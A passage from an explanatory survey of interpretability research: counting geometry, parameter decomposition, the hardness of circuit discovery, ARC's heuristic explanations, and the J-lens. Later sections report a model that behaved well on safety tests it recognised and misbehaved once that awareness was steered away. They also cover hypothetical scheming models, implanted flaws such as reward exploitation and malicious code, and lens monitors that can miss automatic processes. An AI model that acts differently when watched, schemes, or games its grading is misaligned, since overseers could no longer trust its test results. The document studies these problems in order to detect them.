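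Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the total as a position along a curve in a few dimensions of its activation space. Sparse features divide this curve into overlapping stretches. Each feature fires over a limited range of totals, much as a place cell in an animal's brain fires in a particular location. Someone who looked only at the features would see many units doing almost the same job, whereas the position along the curve describes them all with a single number.

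Attention heads then "twist" the curve to compare the count with the line width. A simplified version with circles shows how this can work. Let the count i lie at angle θi and the line width k at angle θk. If a head rotates the second point back by θd, the dot product of the two becomes

cos(θ(k − d − i))

This is largest when exactly d characters are left (k − i = d). Together, heads with different values of d can estimate the remaining space. The model represents this space and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary separates words that fit from words that do not.

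In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same behaviour in open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it places line breaks. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned the task. The curve appeared at about the time the transformer's line breaks became accurate. Deleting the dimensions containing the curve had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed, which suggests that the network had come to depend on the curve.

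### Decomposing the weights

Transcoders imitate a network's layers, and a good imitation can still work differently from the original. The main alternative is parameter decomposition, which splits the network's weights into parts. An early version, by Braun and others in 2025, used gradients to estimate which parts mattered on each input, and trained the most important ones to reproduce the network's output without the rest. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a more scalable method for finding parts with the same properties, which includes removing parts at random during training. Until 2026, researchers had applied these methods only to toy models and one layer of GPT-2 small.

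Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a complete language model, though a small one, with four layers and 67 million weights. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each term in the sum is a simple matrix that detects one direction, v_c, in its input and writes one direction, u_c, to its output. The sum can have more terms than the original matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is a remainder that training keeps small.

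For each input, another network gives every part an importance g_c between 0 and 1. The method multiplies each part by a number m_c between g_c and 1, which can weaken or remove unimportant parts but leaves essential ones unchanged. Training minimises both the effect of these changes on the model's output and the number of important parts. A further penalty discourages parts that are important on many inputs, since such a part may combine several unrelated mechanisms.

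The output must stay the same whichever combination of unimportant parts is removed. If two parts cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important. The same rule prevents the splitting that affects SAEs. If the method divided one mechanism into many near-copies and marked only one as important, some combinations would leave others switched on, making the output too large. There are too many combinations to try them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues use random ones along with ones that an optimiser picks to disrupt the output as much as possible.

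The decomposition had about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. With up to eight times as many parts available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly different count, whereas transcoders used nearly all their extra features. For a given number of active units, the decomposition also reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did. That advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective, although the transcoders then did worse on objectives they had not been trained for.

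The method also works on attention layers. Bushnaq and colleagues found one part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix that together make the model attend to recent tokens. Removing the query part greatly reduced this attention. Both parts extend over several attention heads, so analysing one head at a time would have missed some of this mechanism. As a proof of concept, the researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

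The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the important parts switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training compute. That is close to the 10% for Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary, which replaced only one layer, but the models are too different to compare precisely. Removing parts labelled unimportant can also change the model's predictions. A 20-step search for the most harmful combination of these parts produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original's predictions, where zero means identical, and a 160-step search produced one of 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but they describe theirs as "clearly not at all robust" to the longer search. Even the small Domyn Edge has almost sixty times as many weights as the network they decomposed.

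## What mathematics says about finding the correct explanation

Transcoders and parameter decomposition describe networks in different units, and two fairly accurate descriptions can still disagree. Better methods may resolve some of these disagreements. But however good the methods become, a network may have no single correct explanation, and finding a good explanation may take an impractical amount of computation.

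### Rival explanations of the same network

Different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. One layer of Domyn Edge has 9,728 neurons, and the number of ways to order them has more than 34,000 digits. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also preserves the network's behaviour, as does rotating the residual stream, as described earlier. Symmetries like these are mostly harmless, because an explanation of one version also explains the others once the parts are renamed.

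A more serious problem is that several explanations can fit a single set of weights. Consider a network that answers 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

answer = 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ > ½, otherwise 0

One explanation is that h₁ detects whether at least one input is on, h₂ detects whether both are, and the network outputs 1 if h₁ is active and h₂ is not. Another is that the two neurons together count the active inputs, and the output step checks whether the count is one. A third is that the two neurons together already encode the answer, and the output step only reads it. All three correctly predict the result of copying the relevant activations from a run on one input to a run on another.

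Interventions do rule out some explanations. Suppose an analyst claims that the network outputs 1 whenever exactly one of the neurons is active. This claim holds for all four possible inputs. But if someone switches h₁ off and h₂ on, a state that no input produces, the network outputs 0 rather than the predicted 1.

The explanations that survive here differ mainly in their level of detail, so one could accept them all. Méloux and others showed in 2025 that explanations can differ in more than detail. They studied networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations, and many passed the standard tests. Several algorithms could match the same network perfectly under intervention, and a single algorithm could match several parts of it equally well. In the second case, the explanations place the computation in different parts of the network, which matters to anyone who wants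 to repair it.

Barez and colleagues regard it as an open question whether researchers should expect a single explanation or accept several valid ones. One option is to require only that an explanation supports accurate predictions and successful interventions. Two explanations that agree on every possible input would then be equally good. But researchers can test only some inputs, and explanations that agree on those may predict different behaviour in a new situation, which is where a safety argument would rely on them.

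### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that one widely used test can accept almost anything. It is based on causal abstraction, a formal definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Researchers write down an algorithm with an intermediate variable, then look for an alignment map φ. This is a reversible translation of a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. To test the map, they run the network on inputs A and B and replace the variable's coordinates in run A with those from run B:

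h′ = φ⁻¹(variable part of φ(h_B), remaining part of φ(h_A))

The network finishes its computation from h′, and the researchers compare its answer with the one the algorithm gives after the same replacement. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of answers that match.

Researchers usually allow φ to be only a rotation or a similar linear map, though the definition doesn't require this, and train it to make this accuracy as high as possible. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible map, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, provided five conditions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every layer must have some activation that leads to each possible answer. The network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right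 order, and the network must solve the task.

The map can do this by acting as an enormous lookup table. Because every input produces a distinct activation, φ can identify the input and assign the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After the replacement, φ⁻¹ can translate the result into an activation that makes the network give the required answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but it doesn't show that training can find such a map.

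In their experiments, training often found one. They used indirect-object sentences like those in the GPT-2 small study, and an algorithm whose only variable records the order of the two names. Their flexible version of φ, a small neural network, reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. A random network has no method for the task, so φ must have supplied it. The trained models with 31 and 70 million weights had not learned the task either, but the algorithm still matched them fairly well.

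The choice of maps also affects what researchers conclude about a trained network. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of items both match or both differ. With linear maps, the intermediate results seemed to become much less accessible in the third layer, as an earlier study had found, but flexible maps achieved almost perfect accuracy in every layer.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial matches, but it assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, so the test cannot confirm that they do. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders depend on similar assumptions. Some evidence favours linear maps. On the indirect-object task, their accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitively persuasive but could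 not justify it formally. Even the linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the network itself, so they may also have learned part of the task.

A practical safeguard is to test the map φ on data unlike the data used to train it. The flexible map's accuracy was low when the training and test sentences contained different names. Such a test would be a sensible minimum, but many published matches have not had to pass one this demanding.

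### The cost of finding a small circuit

Even if researchers agreed on what would count as the right explanation, they would still have to find it. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" answer can be checked efficiently given the right evidence. For example, a completed grid is evidence that a sudoku has a solution. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

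Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classified many questions that researchers ask about circuits. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, networks made only of feed-forward layers, and treated each neuron as a unit. Transformers contain such layers, so the results also apply to neuron-level searches there. A whole network always reproduces its own output, so most of the questions concern circuits of limited size.

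| Question | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can some set of at most u neurons reproduce the output alone? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many such sets are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce a chosen output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons include a member of every circuit that suffices alone? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
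| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which circuit suffices alone, and what is one neuron it cannot lose? | Efficient | Open |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | Efficient | Open |

Problems marked #P involve counting solutions, and those marked coNP are NP problems with "yes" and "no" exchanged. The class Σ₂ᵖ is probably harder than NP. One can check a proposed circuit on a single input by running it once, but checking it on all possible inputs is a hard problem, because it could fail on any input left unexamined. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set fail on other inputs, as the indirect-object circuit did on some altered sentences.

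Approximation does not help much. For the questions about sufficiency, removal, patching and membership in every circuit, Adolfi and colleagues ruled out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer. They also ruled out methods that get as close to the best answer as desired given more computing time, and three kinds of method that are usually, but not always, right or fast. These results do not rule out methods with weaker guarantees, such as finding a circuit at most some fixed number of times larger than necessary.

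Similar results exist for explanations in terms of the input. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) found that questions about such explanations become harder to answer as a network gains layers. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest part of the input that determines the output is hard even with one hidden layer. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) showed that, for an input with n parts, even getting within a factor of nearly √n of the smallest explanation is NP-hard or worse. For an image of 10,000 pixels, √n is 100, so, roughly speaking, an efficient algorithm might return a thousand pixels when ten are enough to explain the decision.

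A circuit that suffices alone can be found efficiently by switching off a network's neurons one at a time. The full network gives the original output and an empty one presumably doesn't, so the output must change at some step. The neurons still on just before that step form a circuit, and the circuit needs the neuron removed at that step. For the 350,000 neurons of Domyn Edge, this search would take at most 350,000 runs, whereas the number of possible subsets has about 105,000 digits. But the circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal, may still contain many unnecessary neurons.

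The automated method that Conmy and others published in 2023 also removes one component at a time, leaving it out if the behaviour hardly suffers. Because the method is efficient, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in the table. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it sometimes gives good results because quasi-minimal circuits share some useful properties with the smallest ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds provable guarantees to automated circuit discovery, but its greedy search can also miss the smallest circuit. It finds a circuit that is quasi-minimal or that small changes cannot shrink further, and a quite different circuit could still be smaller.

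### What the hardness results assume

We can conclude that an NP-hard problem has no efficient algorithm only if we assume that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. That assumption is enough for all the hard problems in the table, but the results on randomised approximation need the slightly stronger assumption that random choices don't make NP-hard problems easy. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proved that finding the smallest circuit of a certain kind is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. P ≠ NP would make this problem infeasible too, but the theorem concerns abstract models of biological networks, and Adolfi and colleagues argue that it does not carry over to artificial ones.

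None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the conjecture in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation weakens what one can infer from NP-hardness, because an NP-hard problem can still have an algorithm much faster than trying every possibility. But such an algorithm could still be far too slow. For example, a search that took 2^√n steps would take about 10¹⁷⁸ steps for 350,000 neurons.

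The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matters more for a further set of results. Adolfi and colleagues asked whether the problems become manageable when some quantity is small, such as the number of layers or the size of the circuit. They looked for algorithms whose running time could grow very fast with that quantity but only moderately with the size of the network. For most of the hard questions and most of the quantities they considered, no such algorithm exists if two classes of problems, FPT and W[1], are different. The hypothesis would have implied that they are, so its refutation removes one argument for these results but does not overturn them.

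One exception is useful in practice. If an analyst has already chosen a small group of neurons, an algorithm can check whether the output stays the same when any k of them are removed. The running time grows steeply only with the size of the group. This could help detect backup components like those in the indirect-object circuit.

### Short proofs about a small transformer

A good enough explanation of a network should make its behaviour easier to prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer with one attention head, no feed-forward neurons and about 8,300 weights, calculated from its dimensions. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting weights, and the average accuracy was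 99.92%.

All 151 networks used essentially the same algorithm. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 42 receives almost three million times as much as 30. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Each calculates a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy over all possible inputs.

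| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Separate the model's paths and check only simple inputs | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

Running every input is possible here because there are only about 17 million. Domyn Edge has about 4 × 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. The proof in the second row is shorter because it checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. An attention head outputs a weighted average, and Gross and colleagues proved that if the model is right on all the simple inputs related to a more complicated one, it is right on that one too.

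The proofs in the last two rows simplify further by treating attention as depending only on the size of each number. This is nearly true. When the researchers broke the matrix that controls attention into simpler components, the largest was about 620 times stronger than the next. But a proof must allow for the largest error that whatever it leaves out could cause. Suppose a calculation has 100 small errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 1, but a proof that doesn't take the signs into account must allow for 10. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, and the worst-case errors compounded until the proof guaranteed nothing useful, although the actual error was small.

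This makes compact proofs a demanding test of an explanation. Among proofs of similar length, those for models that fitted the explanation more closely tended to give better bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity. The proofs need no assumption about P and NP, but they cover a toy task whose right answer the researchers could state exactly. They also gave no new qualitative insight into the model.

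### Explanations that stop short of proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded this work, believes that proofs will not be feasible for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a less strict standard. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate, treating parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it. In the example with 100 errors, the heuristic estimate of the total would be about 1, and it would change if someone found a pattern in the signs.

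For the models that find the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But the estimates are not guarantees, because an overlooked pattern can make them too high or too low.

ARC compares explanations by adding two amounts of surprise, measured in bits. The first is the number of arbitrary-looking facts the explanation relies on, and the second is how unlikely the behaviour would still be given only the explanation. ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs that always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs contributes one bit. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, adds one bit but reduces the total to about 107. The full explanation, that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, takes 23 bits to describe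 and leaves no surprise in the behaviour. A lookup table can also be the best explanation if nothing shorter accounts for the behaviour.

ARC now judges its methods by whether they can predict a network's average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs does, with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates why this might matter for safety. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and observing it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew that the events were independent could estimate each event's probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

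ARC has proved that this kind of prediction can take less computation than sampling for networks with random weights. Its algorithm follows the averages, variances and more complicated correlations of the activations from layer to layer without running the network on any input. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, sampling a network of width n takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a small typical error ε, while the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling, but it often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised the code.

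The theorem does not cover trained networks. Training can create complicated correlations that the algorithm would ignore, so the algorithm would need extra information about which ones to follow. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but no complete solution, for a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

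ARC also gives up on explanations that people can understand, which most interpretability researchers want. Its explanations could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, since only an algorithm has to process them. They might help to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, but they would not give an engineer a plain account of how the model works.

### Whether training produces easier cases

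If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem. Proofs of hardness typically use networks specially constructed to encode logic puzzles, and the networks that companies train may be much easier to analyse. Finding the weights with the lowest training error is also NP-hard in general, yet training usually finds weights that work well enough. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because training only has to find some weights that perform well, while an analyst has to explain the particular weights that training produced.

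Some evidence favours the optimistic view. All 151 of Gross and colleagues' transformers learned the same readable algorithm, and the networks that add modulo 113 also have a compact explanation. But these are tiny networks trained on tasks with simple solutions. The NP-complete questions about single inputs can be translated efficiently into logic problems, and existing solvers handle many large logic problems well. But the translation may make the problem much bigger, and no such efficient translation exists for questions about all possible inputs unless Σ₂ᵖ is no harder than NP.

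Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure but think the evidence so far suggests they don't. Automated methods for finding circuits often disagree with one another, perform very differently from task to task and return unfaithful circuits. But the methods may fail because they are crude or because they divide the network into the wrong units, and neither would show that the underlying problem is hard. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a theory of training could explain why particular mechanisms form and could test the assumptions that interpretability researchers make about them. Such a theory might also reveal whether networks have a structure that search algorithms can exploit.

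ARC hopes to avoid the worst case by building the explanation while the network trains. An algorithm that observes every training step has more information than an analyst who receives only the finished weights. ARC conjectures that finding the explanation this way should take about as much computation as the training, which would roughly double the cost of producing a model. It has not proved the conjecture even for simple trained networks.

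The discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, part of a series by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, raises a further problem. A model might be scheming, meaning that it behaves well only until it has a chance to do otherwise. Scheming would not affect the model's performance in training, so a search for the shortest explanation of that performance could miss it. It is unclear how the search could cover scheming without wasting effort on countless irrelevant details.

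In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes that everything a network does very likely has a good explanation. But he thinks it more likely than not that finding such explanations is much harder than training the network, and he puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

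## 2025 to 2026: the largest teams turn to practical uses

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It would instead look for practical safety problems where access to a network's internals might help, and judge its methods by measurable results. Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. These two companies had produced much of the work on SAEs and attribution graphs, so their choices affect what the field is likely to learn.

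### Google DeepMind's reasons

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team gives disappointment with ambitious reverse-engineering as one reason for turning to practical uses. The team thought that this work, its own and others', had made too little progress, and that near-complete explanations were still far out of reach. Networks may spread features over several layers, and the reconstruction error of SAEs shows no sign of disappearing. Networks also compensate for damage, so removing a component doesn't cleanly reveal what it did. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads take over from disabled ones.

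The models had also changed. Most interpretability methods explain how a network chooses a single token, but recent models write a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning in words) and call outside tools before they answer. Each token involves a random choice, which gradients cannot pass through. In a companion post, Google DeepMind describes a way to study such reasoning one sentence at a time. Researchers let the model finish its reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compare how often it reaches the right answer. If the count rises from 40 to 85, the sentence mattered, but a rise from 40 to 50 could easily be chance. This method can pick out the few steps where the network's internals would be worth examining, though it doesn't examine them itself.

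More capable models also gave the team better things to study. Some models now recognise safety tests or find ways to score well without doing the intended task. Researchers can also train "model organisms", which are models with an implanted flaw, and check whether a method detects the flaw.

The team's main rule is to choose a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Examples include finding a model organism's hidden goal and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. In 2024 the team instead tried to lower the reconstruction error of SAEs, without knowing how low it had to be or what a lower error would make possible. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he didn't learn much in the first half of that year. The team learned more from the comparison with linear probes on harmful requests.

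Proxy tasks can mislead as well. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. The team still allows curiosity-driven research, but it aims to limit the exploration to about two weeks and then look for a task that tests the result. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would be useful within two to five, in case very powerful AI arrives by then.

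These changes also lower the standard of proof. Google DeepMind's team considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise, so the team doesn't try to prove that a model is safe. If a model inserted a security flaw into monitoring software, for example, the team would gather evidence on whether the model was scheming or confused. This requires explaining one incident rather than listing everything the model can do.

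### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its safety tests

Google DeepMind's leading example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate of such behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one, but judged by its outputs alone, the result looked like a great success.

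Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress this recognition by steering. In the simplest version, the steering vector is the difference between the activations on two prompts, only one of which suggests a test:

v = h(test) − h(no test)

When researchers subtracted the evaluation-awareness vector from the model's activations, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. This result reversed the conclusion that the tests had seemed to support.

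The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the steering only partly suppressed the awareness and pushing activations in any direction may have side effects. According to Google DeepMind, a core difficulty is verifying that removing the awareness caused the change in behaviour. Still, the result was a good reason not to treat 0% as a measurement of alignment.

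The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not beat it despite years of work on them. Google DeepMind therefore recommends starting with prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought, and developing more complicated methods only if these fail. It also concludes that partial understanding can be enough. It was enough for this audit, but nobody had explained how the model recognised tests or why recognising them changed its behaviour, so it is hard to say whether the same subtraction will work on later models. Google DeepMind is sure that better methods than steering exist for this problem, but doesn't know what they are.

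### The Jacobian lens

Researchers can steer against evaluation awareness only if they already suspect it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool for finding concepts that nobody has chosen in advance. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later.

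An older tool, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at a middle layer and scores every token as if that layer were the last. This works fairly well near the end of a network but badly in earlier layers, where the network may represent the same concept in a different direction.

The J-lens uses derivatives to translate between layers. If someone changes the residual stream slightly at layer ℓ and position t, the final vectors at that position and all later ones also change slightly. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, gives the size and direction of each change. The researchers averaged these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling ordinary training text:

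J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

E stands for the average, norm rescales the vector, W_U gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives the logit lens. For Domyn Edge, each J_ℓ would contain about 6.6 million numbers. Once someone has computed these matrices, reading an activation takes little more than two matrix multiplications.

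Averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect specific to one prompt. Suppose that one direction raises the score of "orange" by 2 in every context, and another raises it by 20 in only one context out of a thousand. Their average effects are 2 and 0.02, so the lens will associate only the first with "orange". But averaging also hides a direction that raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, because its average effect is zero.

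Another existing method, the tuned lens, also uses one linear map per layer, but trains it to match the model's final predictions. The researchers found that it tended to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps. For the Dallas prompt, a lens that shows only "Austin" in the middle layers would not help an analyst looking for the intermediate step, "Texas".

In one demonstration, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. As the model wrote "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". The last few layers showed only the next piece of "crookedly", and none of the arithmetic appeared in the output.

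Readouts from roughly the first third of the network were mostly noise. The basic lens also lists only single tokens, so it cannot show a concept that takes several tokens to write, although the researchers describe extensions that can.

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, addressed a problem with the average itself. Some positions have very noisy derivatives, and the original lens gives every position equal weight. If nine positions have a derivative of 1 and a tenth has one of −50, the average is −4.1, which has the wrong sign. The J++ lens groups similar activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian J_c to each cluster, and combines them with learned weights w_c:

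J_ℓ = Σ_c w_c J_c

In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also calculates the derivatives differently, using a method from an earlier variant, the R-lens, and it filters out spurious words. In the researchers' evaluations, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor. The researchers ask readers to treat the result as they would preliminary work shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

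### The workspace experiments

The July paper also makes a larger claim, based on global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes separately, and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them. People can report this information and reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts planning a shopping trip, which a person can describe, with adjusting posture, which usually happens unnoticed. The researchers asked whether the concepts in the J-lens have a similar role in a language model.

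Every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction. Domyn Edge would have 115,272 of them in 2,560 dimensions, so unrestricted combinations could probably produce any activation. The researchers therefore allowed only a few directions at a time, typically no more than 25, all with positive weights. The activations that these combinations can produce make up what they call the J-space. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

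To test whether this part matters, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". They measured how much of the soccer and rugby directions the activation contained and swapped the two amounts, so that 3 and 0.5, for example, would become 0.5 and 3. They left everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. The model then answered "Rugby".

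This is unsurprising by itself, because the researchers had chosen the directions for their effect on words. They therefore also obtained a vector for each concept without the lens. To do this, they recorded the activation after the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a J-space part, which held a median of 6% to 7% of its variance, and a remainder. They also rescaled the changes to equal size.

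| Directions exchanged | Trials where the new item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

When the researchers also held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values in every layer, the effect of the rest of the vector fell to zero. So the small part of the vector inside the J-space accounts for nearly all of the vector's effect on the model's reports.

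Another experiment shows that the lens can miss information the model uses. The model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When it was asked to predict the word, it gave an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When it was asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the same passage. The information was in the J-space only when the question required naming it. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. A monitor based on the lens could therefore miss a harmful process that works automatically.

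The lens could also raise false alarms. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept, it appeared in the lens more often than when they gave no instruction, and mentioning a concept could have almost as strong an effect as asking the model to concentrate on it. So if a prompt contains the word "fake", the word's appearance in the lens is weak evidence that the model suspects a test.

The lens has nevertheless been useful in safety tests. In some, it showed "fake" or "fictional" although the model had not written that it suspected the scenario was invented, and removing these representations sometimes made the model behave maliciously. This supports the conclusion of the Sonnet 4.5 audit, using a different method. The lens also picked up signs of flaws that the researchers already knew about. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model they had trained to exploit biases in its own grading,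 and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code.

They also used the theory to design a new training method. If a model reasons with concepts it is ready to talk about, teaching it what to say when interrupted might also change how it behaves otherwise. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the original, uninterrupted situations, and removing concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" from the J-space largely reversed the improvement. This is better evidence for the theory than the sports experiment, because the outcome was a change in behaviour rather than a word the lens was built to predict.

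Anthropic published invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in which Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic also requested, treats the lens separately from the claims about the J-space. This is sensible because the lens could be useful even if the comparison with the brain is poor. The researchers themselves don't claim that a transformer has the full structure the theory attributes to the brain. A transformer has no clearly separate input processors, and it shares information within a single pass instead of through repeated loops.

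### Translating activations into text

Someone still has to interpret a list of words such as "reward" and "bias". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that explains activations in whole paragraphs. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is ordinary text.

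The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activation h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover h. Training minimises

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructed activation. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the activation it reaches after reading a description is not the one the researchers want, so a learned linear map and a constant shift have to convert it.

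The verbaliser chooses separate words, so unlike the reconstructor it cannot learn by ordinary gradient descent, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it with reinforcement learning instead. For their open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reward for each is the negative of its reconstruction error. If three descriptions have errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the one with 0.3 more likely and the one with 0.5 less likely.

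Starting with plain copies of the model failed because the verbaliser had never received a middle-layer activation in place of an input word, and it wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many pieces of text, and first trained both copies on pairs of summaries and activations. The reconstructions then explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and 60% to 80% after reinforcement learning.

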